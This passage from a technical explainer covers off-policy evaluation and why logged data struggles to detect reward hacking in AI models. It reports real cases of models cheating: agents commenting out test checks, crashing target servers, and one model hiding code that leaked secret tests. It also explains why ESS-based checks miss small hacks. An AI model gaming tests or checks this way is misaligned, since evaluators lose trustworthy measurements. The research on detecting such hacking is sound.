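A larger log is more likely to contain an example of the exploit. If the old model uses the exploit 1% of the time, 300 records give a 95% chance of at least one example. At a rate of 0.2%, the same chance requires about 1,500 records. Real rates vary a lot. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), described how the centre used an AI tool to search its old agent transcripts for cheating. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software bugs, agents passed by commenting out the checks in at least 0.2% of the logs. On an internal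 cybersecurity benchmark, at least 4.8% of the logs contained a successful solution in which the agent crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended weakness.

Logs from newer models may contain more examples of cheating. According to The Decoder, five models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of their runs on cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), with 475 runs per model. But these rates combine different shortcuts, and the log has to contain the particular one that the model being evaluated uses.

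A developer who suspects a particular exploit can also collect the log differently. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) studies how to choose a logging policy that makes the estimate for a given target policy as accurate as possible. In the three-answer example, if the developer makes the old model write 10% exploits, 55% correct programs and 35% wrong ones in a test environment, the ESS for a large log rises from 2% of the records to 20%. This only works for exploits that somebody has already thought of.

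### Bounds for what the log does not contain

The new model's value has a part that comes from responses the log covers and a part that comes from everything else. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, estimate the covered part by reweighting and put limits on the rest. Call the covered part V_log, let m be the new model's probability of writing something the log doesn't cover, and suppose every reward lies between a and b. Then

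V_log + m × a ≤ V ≤ V_log + m × b

For the log without the exploit, V_log is 0.20 and m is 0.70, so the new model's true value could be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.90. The old model's value of 0.60 is inside that range. More records of correct and wrong programs would make V_log more precise, but the range would stay 0.70 wide.

The true value could be at either end of the range: 0.20 if the unlogged 70% is an exploit, or 0.90 if it is a new method that solves the task properly. The logged prompts, programs, weights and rewards would be identical in both cases, so no test that uses only this information could distinguish them.

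The bounds can sometimes prove that a model got worse. Suppose 20% of another new model's outputs are correct programs, 50% are wrong ones and 30% don't appear in the log. Its true value is at most 0.50, below the old model's 0.60. But if the two rewards agree on every logged record, its proxy value is also at most 0.50, so this model is bad but not hacked.

Plain importance sampling treats unlogged responses as having zero reward, so it returns the low end of the range, 60 × 0.33 / 100 = 0.20, which happens to be the true value here. If the rewards were shifted to run from −1 to 0, and 1 were added back at the end, it would return the high end, 0.90.

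Sachdeva and colleagues prove that this error equals the average reward the target policy gets from responses the logging policy never produces, and that unlimited data does not remove it. In their example, rewards range from −1 to 0, a good policy is worth −0.1, and a bad one is worth −0.7. The estimate gives every response that the log cannot contain a reward of zero, the best possible score on this scale. If the bad policy puts at least 60% of its probability on such responses, an analyst who picks the policy with the highest estimate may pick the bad one.

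To use the bounds, the analyst needs m, which can be estimated as one minus the average weight if the recorded probabilities are right. Here the estimate is 0.70. *Control Variate Diagnostics for Detecting Problems in Logged Bandit Feedback* (London and Joachims, 2022) turns the average weight into a statistical test for faulty logs. With ten possible actions and 100,000 simulated records, the test almost always detected the problem when the rarest action was unavailable in a tenth of the records. It was less reliable for smaller gaps.

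London and Joachims also describe cases in which the average weight is 1 although the log is faulty. In one case that matters for language models, the new model has learned to reproduce the old model's probabilities on the logged examples, so every weight is near 1 whatever the new model does elsewhere. A company that trains its new model on the log should therefore check the weights on records it kept out of training.

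Khan and colleagues narrow the range by assuming that the same action earns similar rewards on similar inputs. The analyst sets a limit on how quickly rewards can change as inputs differ, and can repeat the calculation with other limits to see how much the conclusion depends on that choice. This could help detect reward hacking if the old model used an exploit on some kinds of task and the new model used it on others.

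It would not help with an exploit that the old model never used. For that, the analyst would have to assume that similar *responses* earn similar rewards, which has the same weakness as OTROPE's matching. Suppose the analyst assumes that two programs with nearly the same text differ by at most 0.2 in average correctness, and that the exploit looks much like a correct program. The exploit's true reward would then be at least 0.8, and the range would shrink to between 0.76 and 0.90, far above the actual value of 0.20.

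### How should an exploit be scored?

Even when the data include many exploits, the estimate depends on how the evaluator scores them. METR (2026), which tests frontier AI models, had this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR measures a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the test used over 100 coding tasks.

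METR says a model cheats when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. On another, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

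The table shows METR's estimates under three scoring rules, next to what the same rules would give for the new model in the three-answer example.

| Treatment of cheating | METR's estimate | 95% interval | Three-answer example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 0.20 |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 0.67 |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given | 0.90 |

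METR ran the model itself, so poor coverage cannot explain these differences. The scoring rule alone changes the estimate by a factor of more than 20. As Transformer notes, an estimate of 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours would put it far ahead of both.

METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Deleting exploits from an off-policy log has the same effect as never recording them.

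METR usually counts cheating as failure. This is clearly right for a user who needs a working program, but less clearly right for someone who wants to know what the model can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if the shortcut had not been there. The true reward depends on the evaluator's question. CAISI similarly defines cheating, for measurement purposes, by what the evaluator intended, whether or not the model understood that it was breaking a rule.

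An evaluator can add a true reward to a log years later if the log contains enough detail. CAISI gives its AI reviewers the original score, information about the intended solution, and the full transcript, including every tool call and its result. The information about the intended solution made the reviewers better at spotting shortcuts. If the log had kept only each agent's final answer and score, nobody could have found out that an agent had looked the answer up online.

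Reviewers also miss exploits, so CAISI reports its rates as lower bounds. AISI checks transcripts by hand for the capability results it publishes, and says only that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating went unnoticed. In the three-answer example, reviewers who mistake 20% of exploits for correct programs would estimate the new model's true value at 0.34 instead of 0.20, which is still an obvious fall from 0.60. If they missed 58% of exploits, they would see no fall.

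### Why a learned reward does not fill the gap

A company with no true rewards for the exploit could try to predict them. In the three-answer example, if the reward model is right about the other two answers, the direct method's estimate is 0.20 plus 0.70 times the predicted reward for the exploit. If the model predicts a reward of 1 because the exploit resembles correct programs, the estimate is 0.90. If it predicts the average reward of the logged programs, 0.60, the estimate is 0.62. Both estimates are within the earlier bounds, and nothing in the log shows which prediction is better.

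The prediction is likely to be too high if the company also trained the new model against that reward model. If 100 responses all have a true reward of 0.5, and the reward model's errors average zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest predicted reward will typically be about 0.75, although that response is no better than the rest. Training increases the probability of high-scoring responses, so it favours those the reward model overrates. A reward model that is accurate on average for the old model's responses can therefore greatly overestimate the rewards of the new model's.

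Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) analyse this problem for models that learn from human preferences in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers show people pairs of responses from an initial model, fit a reward model to their choices, and then train the language model to score well on it. If the reward model is too simple to match human judgement everywhere, the version that best fits the initial model's responses is generally not the best fit for the trained model's responses, even with more data from the initial model.

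One remedy is to pause training from time to time and refit the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to those the current model would be likely to produce. Each comparison's weight is the product of its two responses' importance weights. In a small artificial task where each action was a point on a plane, the true reward rose at first and then fell under standard training. With reweighting, it came close to the best possible value after three rounds.

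Ackermann and colleagues also tested the method on text summaries, using a large reward model in place of human judges. Summaries from a one-billion-parameter language model beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after standard training and 73.6% of the time after three rounds with the new method, averaged over three runs.

The importance weights probably did not cause most of this gain. To control the variance, Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into 1.014. They also changed the penalty that keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself, using the model from the previous round as the reference instead of the initial one. In a separate single-run comparison, standard training won 59.6% of the time, the full method won 71.7%, and changing the penalty while keeping the original reward model won 67.5%. If none of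 the old comparisons includes a particular exploit, reweighting them cannot teach the reward model that people dislike it.

Training can also favor a bad response when the data contain only a few examples of it. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) consider three possible responses, with preference data that contain many examples of the best one and hardly any of a poor one. If these two responses differ in reward by 1, the standard model of preferences predicts that people will choose the poor one 27% of the time. If the poor response appears in one comparison and wins by chance, several common training methods can give it a lot of probability.

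Rashidinejad and Tian prove that, for data sets of any size, there are cases where this has about a 10% or greater chance of leaving the trained model more than 0.15 below the best achievable average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. A penalty for moving away from the initial model does not prevent it. The reverse can also happen, when a good response with few examples loses its comparison by chance and the trained model stops using it.

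Off-policy evaluation is just as sensitive to one wrong label. In the log of 100 programs with one exploit, the exploit has 70% of the weight. If the reviewer marks it as correct by mistake, the self-normalised estimate of the new model's true value rises from 0.20 to 0.90. With ten exploits in a log of 1,000, one such mistake would raise the estimate only to 0.27.

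## Does hacking always take a policy away from the logged behaviour?

An analyst can calculate the importance weights without grading any responses. If every hacked policy had to move far from the logging policy, a collapse of the weights would be a warning of hacking.

A large hack has to move the policy far from the logged behaviour, as long as the proxy was reasonable to begin with. But a small hack can stay close, and a real improvement can move the policy further than a hack does.

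### Proxies that hold for ordinary behaviour

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from the idea that designers picture ordinary behaviour and choose a proxy that tracks the real goal there. In one traffic simulator, the goal is short commutes and the proxy is the average speed of all cars, and the two are correlated when cars drive much as humans do. A policy trained on speed alone learned to stop a car on the on-ramp permanently. Motorway traffic then moved faster because nobody merged into it, but the cars behind the stopped one never arrived. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so the proxy's flaw didn't show up in ordinary traffic.

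In their definition, a proxy is *r-correlated* if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the behaviour of a base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy. With the logging policy as the base, this is close to the definition of a hacked policy used so far, but it also requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward over the logging policy's behaviour. This excludes cases like training on the true reward with its sign reversed, which would lower the true reward only because the score was never a sensible proxy.

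The definition allows the two rewards to differ by any amount on responses that the base policy rarely writes. In the earlier three-answer example, where 1% of the old model's responses were exploits, the correlation between the two rewards is 0.98.

### How far a hack has to move

Express both rewards as standard deviations above or below their averages under the logging policy. Call the results P for the proxy and T for the true reward. Then split P into the part that T predicts and a remainder E:

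P = r × T + E

Under the logging policy, E averages zero, is uncorrelated with T, and has a variance of 1 − r².

Now let g be the average of P under the new policy, and t the average of T. These are the changes in proxy and true reward, in standard deviations. Averaging the equation over the new policy's responses gives

g = r × t + (average of E under the new policy)

If the true reward has fallen, t is negative, so the average of E has to be larger than g. The new policy can only achieve this by moving probability towards responses with a high E, which are the ones the proxy overrates. The average of E under the new policy equals the average of w × E under the old one. Since E averages zero there, this is the covariance of w and E, which cannot exceed the product of their standard deviations. The standard deviation of w is √χ², so

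g < √(χ² × (1 − r²)), and therefore χ² > g² / (1 − r²)

Because the effective sample size (ESS) is a share 1 / (1 + χ²) of a large log, every hacked policy is subject to a ceiling:

ESS / n < (1 − r²) / (1 − r² + g²)

For a proxy gain of one standard deviation and r = 0.7, the limit is 0.51 / 1.51, or about 34%. An honest policy also has to change its behaviour to raise its proxy reward, so the same reasoning, without the split, limits every policy to 1 / (1 + g²).

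| Proxy gain (standard deviations) | Any policy | Hacked, r = 0.5 | Hacked, r = 0.7 | Hacked, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 94% | 92% | 89% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 75% | 67% | 43% |
| 1 | 50% | 43% | 34% | 16% |
| 2 | 20% | 16% | 11% | 5% |

With a better proxy, hacking has to take the policy further from the logged behaviour, because the responses that the proxy overrates are rarer or are overrated by less. But when rewards are pass-or-fail, the gains are often small when measured in standard deviations. If the old model passes 60% of tasks, the standard deviation is 49 percentage points, so a model that passes every task has gained only 0.82 standard deviations.

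### A hack that stays close and an improvement that does not

Suppose the old model writes 60% correct programs, 35% wrong ones and 5% exploits, and the new model writes 50%, 20% and 30%. The pass rate rises from 65% to 80% while correctness falls from 60% to 50%, so the new model is hacked. The weights are 0.83, 0.57 and 6, and the ESS is 43% of the log. This is below the 66% ceiling for this case, but most analysts would be pleased with 43%. If reviewers had graded 1,000 logged programs, the estimate of the new model's correctness would have a standard error of only 2.4 points.

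Smaller hacks are even harder to detect from the effective sample size (ESS). If 59% of the new model's programs were correct, 33% were wrong and 8% were exploits, the model would still meet the definition of hacking, but the ESS would be 98%.

The opposite case is a model that used to solve 1% of a set of hard problems and now solves 90% of them without exploits. Its ESS is about 1%. An alarm triggered by an ESS below 34%, or even below 2%, would flag this model and miss both hacked ones.

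Real models would constantly trigger an alarm based on low effective sample size (ESS). In Landesberg and Narayan's benchmark, the larger Llama model had an ESS of 0.7% even though its quality was similar to the logging policy's. Much of the distance between two language models comes from differences in wording that affect neither reward.

### Using the bound to clear a policy

The bound is more useful for ruling out hacking than for detecting it. If the ESS is above the ceiling, the true reward cannot have fallen. With a proxy gain of one standard deviation and r = 0.7, an ESS of 40% would rule out hacking, while an ESS of 20% would be possible with or without it.

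The range in which this works is narrow, because no policy with that proxy gain can have an ESS above 50%. In some cases the range is empty. For any r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case in which some policy improves both rewards, but the bound cannot confirm an improvement for any policy that stays within the log's coverage. So if the bound fails to confirm that a policy is an improvement, that is weak evidence against the policy.

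To calculate the ceiling, an analyst needs r, which requires true rewards for at least some of the old model's responses. An analyst who has them can often estimate the new model's true reward directly, most easily when the ESS is high. The bound is most useful when r comes from somewhere else, such as an earlier audit of the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues show that if a learned reward model's mean squared error on the base policy's responses is at most ε times the variance of the true reward, then r is at least 1 − ε. For example, if the error is 30% of the variance, r is at least 0.7.

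The proof also assumes that the base policy can produce everything the new policy does, and it uses the true χ² and r, which may differ from estimates made from a finite log. The log of 100 programs without an exploit had an ESS of 98, and its two rewards agreed on every record, so an analyst would estimate r as 1. With r = 1, the ceiling for a hacked policy is zero, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that a model whose correctness had fallen from 60% to 20% was not hacking.

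The average weight of 0.30 would reveal that mistake, and so would running the new model's programs through the unit tests, where 90% would pass instead of the 66% estimated from the log. A policy that raises the pass rate from 60% to 90%, a gain of 0.61 standard deviations, cannot have an ESS above about 73%.

### Small changes at every step

For a single response to a prompt, the bound uses the ordinary divergence between the two models' response probabilities. For an agent that acts many times, the divergence has to account for both the situations the agent reaches and the actions it takes in them. Laidlaw and colleagues use the *occupancy measure*, the share of time a policy spends in each combination of situation and action, with later steps counting for less.

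Comparing actions alone can miss a hack. In a simulator of insulin treatment for diabetes, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. One policy chose slightly lower doses than the base policy in each situation, and over time these differences took the patient's blood glucose far outside the healthy range.

The same could happen with a coding agent. Suppose that at each step the old agent has a 0.1% chance of abandoning the task and starting to tamper with the tests, and the new agent has a 0.2% chance. At any one step the two are almost identical, with an ESS of 99.9%. After 500 steps, the old agent has started tampering in 39% of its runs and the new one in 63%. If they differ in no other way, the ESS for complete runs is about 79%, so even the correct calculation would cause little concern.

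Laidlaw and colleagues prove that any penalty based on the average difference between two policies' actions has this weakness. For each such penalty, there is a case where a policy gains more proxy reward than the penalty subtracts, while its true reward falls.

### Keeping a policy close during training

If large hacks require a policy to move far from the logged behaviour, limiting that distance should prevent them. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this by subtracting a penalty for χ² from the proxy reward during training. They compared this penalty with the usual one, which uses the *KL divergence*, the average logarithm of the importance weight under the new policy. Because of the logarithm, a few responses with very large weights add much less to the KL divergence than to χ².

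In the language-model experiment, a model with 1.4 billion parameters learned from a reward model with only 70 million. A reward model with 8 billion parameters provided the "true" reward, so the results depend on a better proxy standing in for human judgement. These are median results over five training runs, using the best penalty strength for each method:

| Training | True reward |
|---|---|
| Base policy, before training | 16.37 |
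| No penalty | 9.16 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 |
| χ² penalty | 16.94 |

The difference between the two penalties is small, but the χ² penalty gave more consistent results. When GPT-4o-mini compared each trained model's answers with the base policy's, all five models trained with the χ² penalty won between 52% and 54% of the time. One of the five models trained with the KL penalty hacked the reward so badly that it won only 12% of the time.

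Both penalties had to be set to the right strength. At a tenth of its best strength, the χ² penalty hardly helped, and the true reward fell to 9.20. When the penalty was a thousand times its best strength, the true reward was 16.13, slightly below the base policy's. The table of results lists only true rewards, so this drop could be a small hack close to the base policy or a side effect of training that raised neither the true reward nor the proxy reward.

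### Best-of-N selection

Best-of-N sampling is a useful test because it stays within the log's coverage and its importance weights never exceed N. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the chi-squared divergence of best-of-N as (N − 1)² / (2N − 1), so the effective sample size (ESS) is (2N − 1) / N² times the size of the log.

The formula assumes that no two responses have the same score. If the model often gives the same response, selection has less effect, because a response that the old model writes 10% of the time can never have a weight above 10. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows examples where the exact KL divergence levels off as N grows, while the usual formula, log N − (N − 1) / N, keeps rising.

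Given the divergence, we can use the earlier bound to find how strongly a score must correlate with the true reward to guarantee that selection won't lower the average true reward on a prompt. The last column gives this threshold, assuming the scores of the old model's responses to that prompt follow a bell curve.

| N | ESS as a share of the log | Average gain in score (standard deviations) | Correlation that rules out harm |
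|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 44% | 1.03 | 0.42 |
| 16 | 12% | 1.77 | 0.76 |
| 64 | 3.1% | 2.34 | 0.91 |
| 256 | 0.8% | 2.83 | 0.97 |

Choosing the best of four responses is safe even with a mediocre score, but choosing the best of 256 is guaranteed to be safe only if the score is nearly perfect. The score has to correlate with correctness among responses to the *same* prompt. A score can correlate well with correctness across a benchmark just because it is higher on easy problems, which doesn't help in choosing between two answers to one problem.

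Schweisthal and colleagues measured the ESS on GSM8K with 3,973 logged prompts. It fell to about 25 at N = 256, where the formula gives 31. Most of the gap probably comes from estimating each response's rank against a pool of 511 others. With that pool size and no ties, the expected ESS is about 23. At N = 512, the ESS was about 10, and only 0.5% of the prompts had any weight.

The experiments combined three language models with two scoring models, OASST and Skywork. The table shows how selecting the best of 256 answers changed accuracy on separate test problems, in percentage points.

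| Language model | Selected by OASST | Selected by Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +4.2 | +23.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.5 | +15.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | −1.5 | +3.1 |

The ESS formula depends only on N, so the ESS is the same for all six combinations. Two of them are hacked policies, and one improves accuracy by almost 24 points. We cannot use the weights to tell them apart, so any evidence of hacking has to come from the logged correctness.

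For the Qwen model with OASST, that evidence was too weak to detect the real fall of 1.5 points, because the doubly robust estimate at N = 256 was typically off by 5.8 points. Reducing the typical error to half the size of the fall would take around 60 times as many prompts. The log had bounded weights, full coverage and a true reward on every record, which is close to the best case for off-policy evaluation.

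Schweisthal and colleagues also tested how often an analyst would pick a harmful N from such a log. For Qwen with OASST, N = 1 (no selection) was the best choice on their list. Picking the N with the highest doubly robust estimate gave lower accuracy than N = 1 in 73% of 100 repetitions, with an average loss of 0.8 points. Picking a larger N only if a confidence bound showed an improvement over N = 1 reduced the rate of harm to 14%, or to 1% with plain importance sampling.

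The cautious rule gives up some real improvements. With Skywork as the scoring model, the best of 256 would have gained 3.1 points for Qwen. The cautious rule gained 2.2 points with the doubly robust estimator and 0.4 with importance sampling.

The remaining harm is partly due to confidence intervals that are too narrow. At N = 256, the doubly robust estimator's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 75% to 90% of the time, depending on the combination of models. So few records carry weight that a log can easily miss the responses that would have revealed the estimator's error. Adding N = 512 to the choices raised the cautious rule's rate of harm with the doubly robust estimator from 14% to 33% for Qwen and from 12% to 24% for Llama.

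Harm was easier to avoid in a synthetic test with a much larger hack. The old policy took one of several poor actions 4% of the time, and the scoring model greatly overrated them. Selecting the best of 8 samples by the model's score raised the average reward by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, but selecting the best of 256 lowered it by 0.39. With 4,096 records, both rules avoided harm in all 300 repetitions with either estimator.

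## What happened when hacked policies were tested against logs?

In theory, a hacked policy can stay close to the logged behaviour or move far from it. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* seems to report the only experiment that has scored policies known to hack against another policy's log. All three were so far from the logged behaviour that the estimate depended almost entirely on fewer than ten of the 2,000 logged games. But a policy with no loss of true reward was just as far away, and none of the statistics computed from the importance weights passed a test for being specific to hacking.

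The study is the work of one person, apparently Jules Roussel (the code is on the account JulesRoussel2001), and has not been peer reviewed.

### The game and its flawed score

In Wordle, a player has six guesses to find a hidden word. After each guess, a green tile marks a letter in the right position, and a yellow tile marks a letter that belongs elsewhere in the word. Roussel used a very small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and limited its guesses to 156 words. With so few options, the model can score every word at every turn, which gives exact importance weights and rules out the faulty probabilities that affected the Chatbot Arena benchmark.

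The model first learned to play by imitating 24,000 moves from a scripted player that favoured words consistent with the clues. Reinforcement learning then turned this model into the logging policy, which solved 58% of its games. The logging policy played 2,000 games for the log, choosing a random word 15% of the time so that every word had a probability of at least 0.15 / 156, or about 0.1%.

The true score rewards solving the word, with more points for solving it in fewer guesses. The proxy gives points for coloured tiles, averaged over the turns of a game, and gives more points for yellow than for green. A player can exploit the proxy by putting known letters in the wrong positions and delaying the answer.

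The proxy is still reasonable for ordinary play. The logging policy earned 1.72 times as much as random guessing, and the proxy had a correlation of 0.67 with the true score. Roussel excluded a version that rewarded only yellow tiles because its correlation with the true score was −0.16. A policy counted as hacked if, over 200 games, its proxy score was higher than the starting model's and its true score was lower.

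### Reinforcement learning did not produce a lasting hack

Roussel tried seven times to produce a reward-hacking policy by training on flawed proxies. The early runs mostly produced policies that played better. One, trained on the yellow-heavy proxy, solved 68% of its games, compared with 57.5% for the starting model.

A likely reason is that a realistic exploiter would gain only about 0.04 in average proxy score over a normal player. Roussel then rewarded the total over the game instead of the average, which made long games score much higher, with about 3.3 points for an exploiter against 2.0 for a fast solver. In the first run that combined this change with the yellow-heavy proxy, games lengthened to the full six turns about 80% of the way through training but shortened to 3.75 turns by the end. Removing the penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't produce a lasting hack either.

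The policy from the middle of that run would have been a valuable test case because its exploit came from training on the reward. The log test used only the final policy, which was no longer hacked.

Roussel therefore wrote a *farmer*, a scripted player that picks the guesses expected to earn the most proxy reward and avoids words that might be the answer. Training the language model to imitate it produced these hackers for the log test:

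- The *full farmer* learned from 16,000 of the script's moves. It solved only 12.5% of its games.
- The *light farmer* learned from 4,000 moves and solved 24%.
- The *late solver* imitated a script that farmed for the first four or five turns and then tried to solve the word. It solved 64.5% of its games, more than the starting model's 53%, but so slowly that its true score fell from 0.245 to 0.207.

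An earlier late solver had farmed for exactly four turns. It met the test for hacking, with a fall of 0.051 in true score, but a flaw in the random number generator had given the policies different secret words. Roussel had lost the model's weights and had to train it again. When every policy played the same words, the true scores of two retrained copies changed by −0.002 and +0.002, and Roussel withdrew the claim that the policy was hacked.

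The remaining late solver's true score fell by 0.038, which is less than the fall that disappeared. Its score was lower on 35% of the secret words and higher on about 36%, so the overall fall depends on the individual falls being larger than the rises. Roussel reports that a second run of the same recipe gave identical results, but an exact repeat cannot show whether the first result was luck. A neighbouring version that farmed for five turns is better support, because its true score fell by 0.119. A version between four and five turns should show a fall between 0 and 0.119.

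### What the weights showed

The test against logs covered eight policies. The estimates below use self-normalised importance sampling on whole games, and the measured values come from games each policy played.

| Policy | True score compared with the starting model | ESS as a share of the log | Estimated proxy | Measured proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless drift | about the same | 0.64 | 0.397 to 0.413 | 0.385 to 0.401 |
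| Trained on the proxy, no lasting hack | slightly lower | 0.48 | 0.396 | 0.382 |
| Worse policy | lower | 0.12 | 0.365 | 0.355 |
| Improved policy | much higher | 0.03 | 0.492 | 0.492 |
| Withdrawn late solver | about the same | 0.00 | 0.504 | 0.563 |
| Light farmer | much lower | 0.00 | 0.321 | 0.443 |
| Late solver | lower | 0.00 | 0.507 | 0.524 |
| Full farmer | much lower | 0.00 | 0.525 | 0.525 |

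Before the test, Roussel decided to trust an estimate only if its effective sample size (ESS) was at least 100 games, which was 5% of the log. The three policies above this threshold all had errors of around 0.01. The harmless drift was a fairly easy case because it came from repeating the logging policy's training with a different seed and slightly different settings. The worse policy was a more informative test. It came from fine-tuning the starting model on its own games with the highest proxy reward, which lowered both scores. The estimate from the log correctly placed its proxy score below the logging policy's 0.396.

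A collapsed ESS did not separate hackers from harmless policies, contrary to Roussel's early hypothesis. The improved policy, which had learned from another 24,000 moves by the original scripted player, had a true score of 0.527, more than double the logging policy's 0.256. Yet its ESS was only 3%, below the threshold. An alarm based on the threshold would have flagged this policy along with the hackers, but not the policy that had become worse.

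Roussel's training methods may explain the ESS values better than hacking does. All five policies below the threshold learned by imitating a script, and all three above it learned from the model's own games. Reinforcement learning usually changes a policy in small steps, while imitation can teach it moves it would never have tried. None of the hacking policies were trained with reinforcement learning, so their collapsed weights are weak evidence about policies that learn to hack that way.

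### Accurate estimates of the wrong quantity

Some estimates were accurate even though their ESS was below the threshold. The full farmer's estimate was correct to three decimal places with an ESS of less than ten games. Luck probably played a part, because the light farmer's estimate was off by 0.12. Without the measured values, an analyst could not have known which estimate to trust.

Even perfect estimates would not have revealed the reward hacking, because all the published estimates are of the proxy. The estimates from the log were 0.507 for the late solver and 0.492 for the improved policy. Anyone choosing by these estimates would have picked the late solver, whose true score was 0.207, compared with 0.527 for the improved policy.

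The log also contained true scores, which Roussel used in a later test but did not report as separate estimates for each policy. Those estimates could have shown that the improved policy was not reward hacking, because its true score was 0.27 higher than the logging policy's. Its ESS was about 60 games, so the standard error would have been roughly 0.07 at most if the true score of a game lies between 0 and 1. The late solver's true score fell by only 0.05, which was too little to detect with fewer than ten games.

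The average weight should be close to 1, and in some cases a much lower value would have been a sign of missing behaviour. The sum of the weights cannot exceed the ESS multiplied by the largest weight. For the late solver, the ESS was below 10 and the largest weight was 64, so the average over 2,000 games was below 0.32. For the withdrawn policy, the average was below 0.08. The unnormalised estimates were correspondingly low, at 0.19 and 0.11, compared with measured values of 0.52 and 0.56.

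This happened even though the random guesses gave every word a positive probability. If a hacker plays a specific pair of words that the logging policy would choose only at random, that pair appears about once in a million attempts. A low average weight doesn't identify hacking either, since the withdrawn policy had the lowest upper limit.

### Comparing policies at the same distance

A hacked policy far from the log will look different from a harmless policy close to it, even if hacking doesn't cause the difference. Roussel therefore looked for a harmless policy at the same distance from the log as each hacked policy, measured by the variance of the weights. The candidates were versions of the harmless drift policy with different sampling temperatures.

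This failed for both farmers. The drift policy needed a temperature above 2 to reach the full farmer's variance, and at that temperature it solved only 24% to 28% of its games and no longer counted as harmless. For the late solver, a temperature of 0.8 matched closely, with a variance ratio of 0.84. This control was better than the logging policy, solving 69% of its games with a true score of 0.347.

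Roussel split the log into 20 parts of 100 games and computed six statistics for both policies on each part. A statistic counted as specific to hacking only if its correlation with the gap between the estimated proxy and the estimated true score was at least 0.15 larger than its correlation with the variance of the weights, ignoring the signs.

| Statistic | Which policy looked more abnormal | Correlation with the gap | Correlation with the variance | Correlation needed |
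|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESS | hacker | −0.44 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Evenness of the weights (entropy) | hacker | −0.42 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Share of weight in the top 1% of games | hacker | 0.43 | −0.36 | 0.51 |
| Estimated proxy | hacker, less clearly | −0.04 | −0.17 | 0.32 |
| Largest weight | control | 0.25 | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Variance of the weights | control | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.15 |

None of the six passed, although the first three separated the two policies perfectly across the 20 parts. Roussel did not relax the criterion for the near misses.

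Neither a pass nor a failure means much under such a weak criterion. Two of the statistics could not have passed, because passing required a correlation above 1. For the others, the problem is that the real gap is the same in every part of the log, since the late solver is one fixed policy with a proxy score of about 0.53 and a true score of about 0.21. Only the estimate of the gap varies, and that variation is sampling noise. With collapsed weights, the estimate for a part depends on a handful of its 100 games, sometimes perhaps only one. As Roussel acknowledges, ESS may correlate with this estimate just because both come from the same unstable weights.

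A correlation over 20 points is also imprecise. If −0.44 comes from the 20 parts, its 95% interval runs from about −0.74 to 0, so missing the 0.50 threshold by 0.06 is well within sampling error. A better test would compare many policies with different real gaps.

The perfect separation by ESS is not good evidence for a hacking signal either, because the hacker and its control were probably poorly matched in distance from the logging policy. The ESS share is m² / (m² + v), where m is the average weight and v is the variance. With v = 5, the ESS is 17% if the average weight is 1, but 0.2% if it is 0.1. The late solver and its control had similar variances, so the late solver's consistently lower ESS must come mainly from a lower average weight. More of its behaviour was missing from the log, and missing games add nothing to the measured variance. The late solver was therefore probably much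 further from the logging policy than its control, and the ESS may have separated them by distance alone.

### Words the logging policy would almost never play

Roussel found a more promising pattern in *%floor*, the share of a policy's guesses that go to words with about the minimum probability in the log. The logging policy would play these words almost only at random.

| Policy | Share of guesses at the floor | ESS as a share of the log |
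|---|---|---|
| Improved policy | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Trained on the proxy, no lasting hack | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| Harmless drift | 0.05 | 0.64 |
| Worse policy | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Withdrawn late solver | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Late solver | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Full farmer | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Light farmer | 0.16 | 0.00 |

The improved policy shows why this measure can be useful alongside the ESS. It played very differently from the logging policy, but almost always chose words that were also plausible under the logging policy. A player who gets better at Wordle without cheating might well do this, by choosing the best of several sensible words more often.

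The floor share and the ESS can differ because the floor share does not measure how a policy spreads its unusual guesses. If a policy spreads 12% of its guesses evenly over 150 unfamiliar words, each word gets a probability of 0.08%, slightly less than in the log, so the weights stay below 1. If it puts 15% on a single unfamiliar word, that word has a weight of about 156. The worse policy may have kept an ESS of 12% because it spread its unusual guesses over many words. Roussel suggested a similar explanation, that the policy's differences were spread over many small changes, but did not test it.

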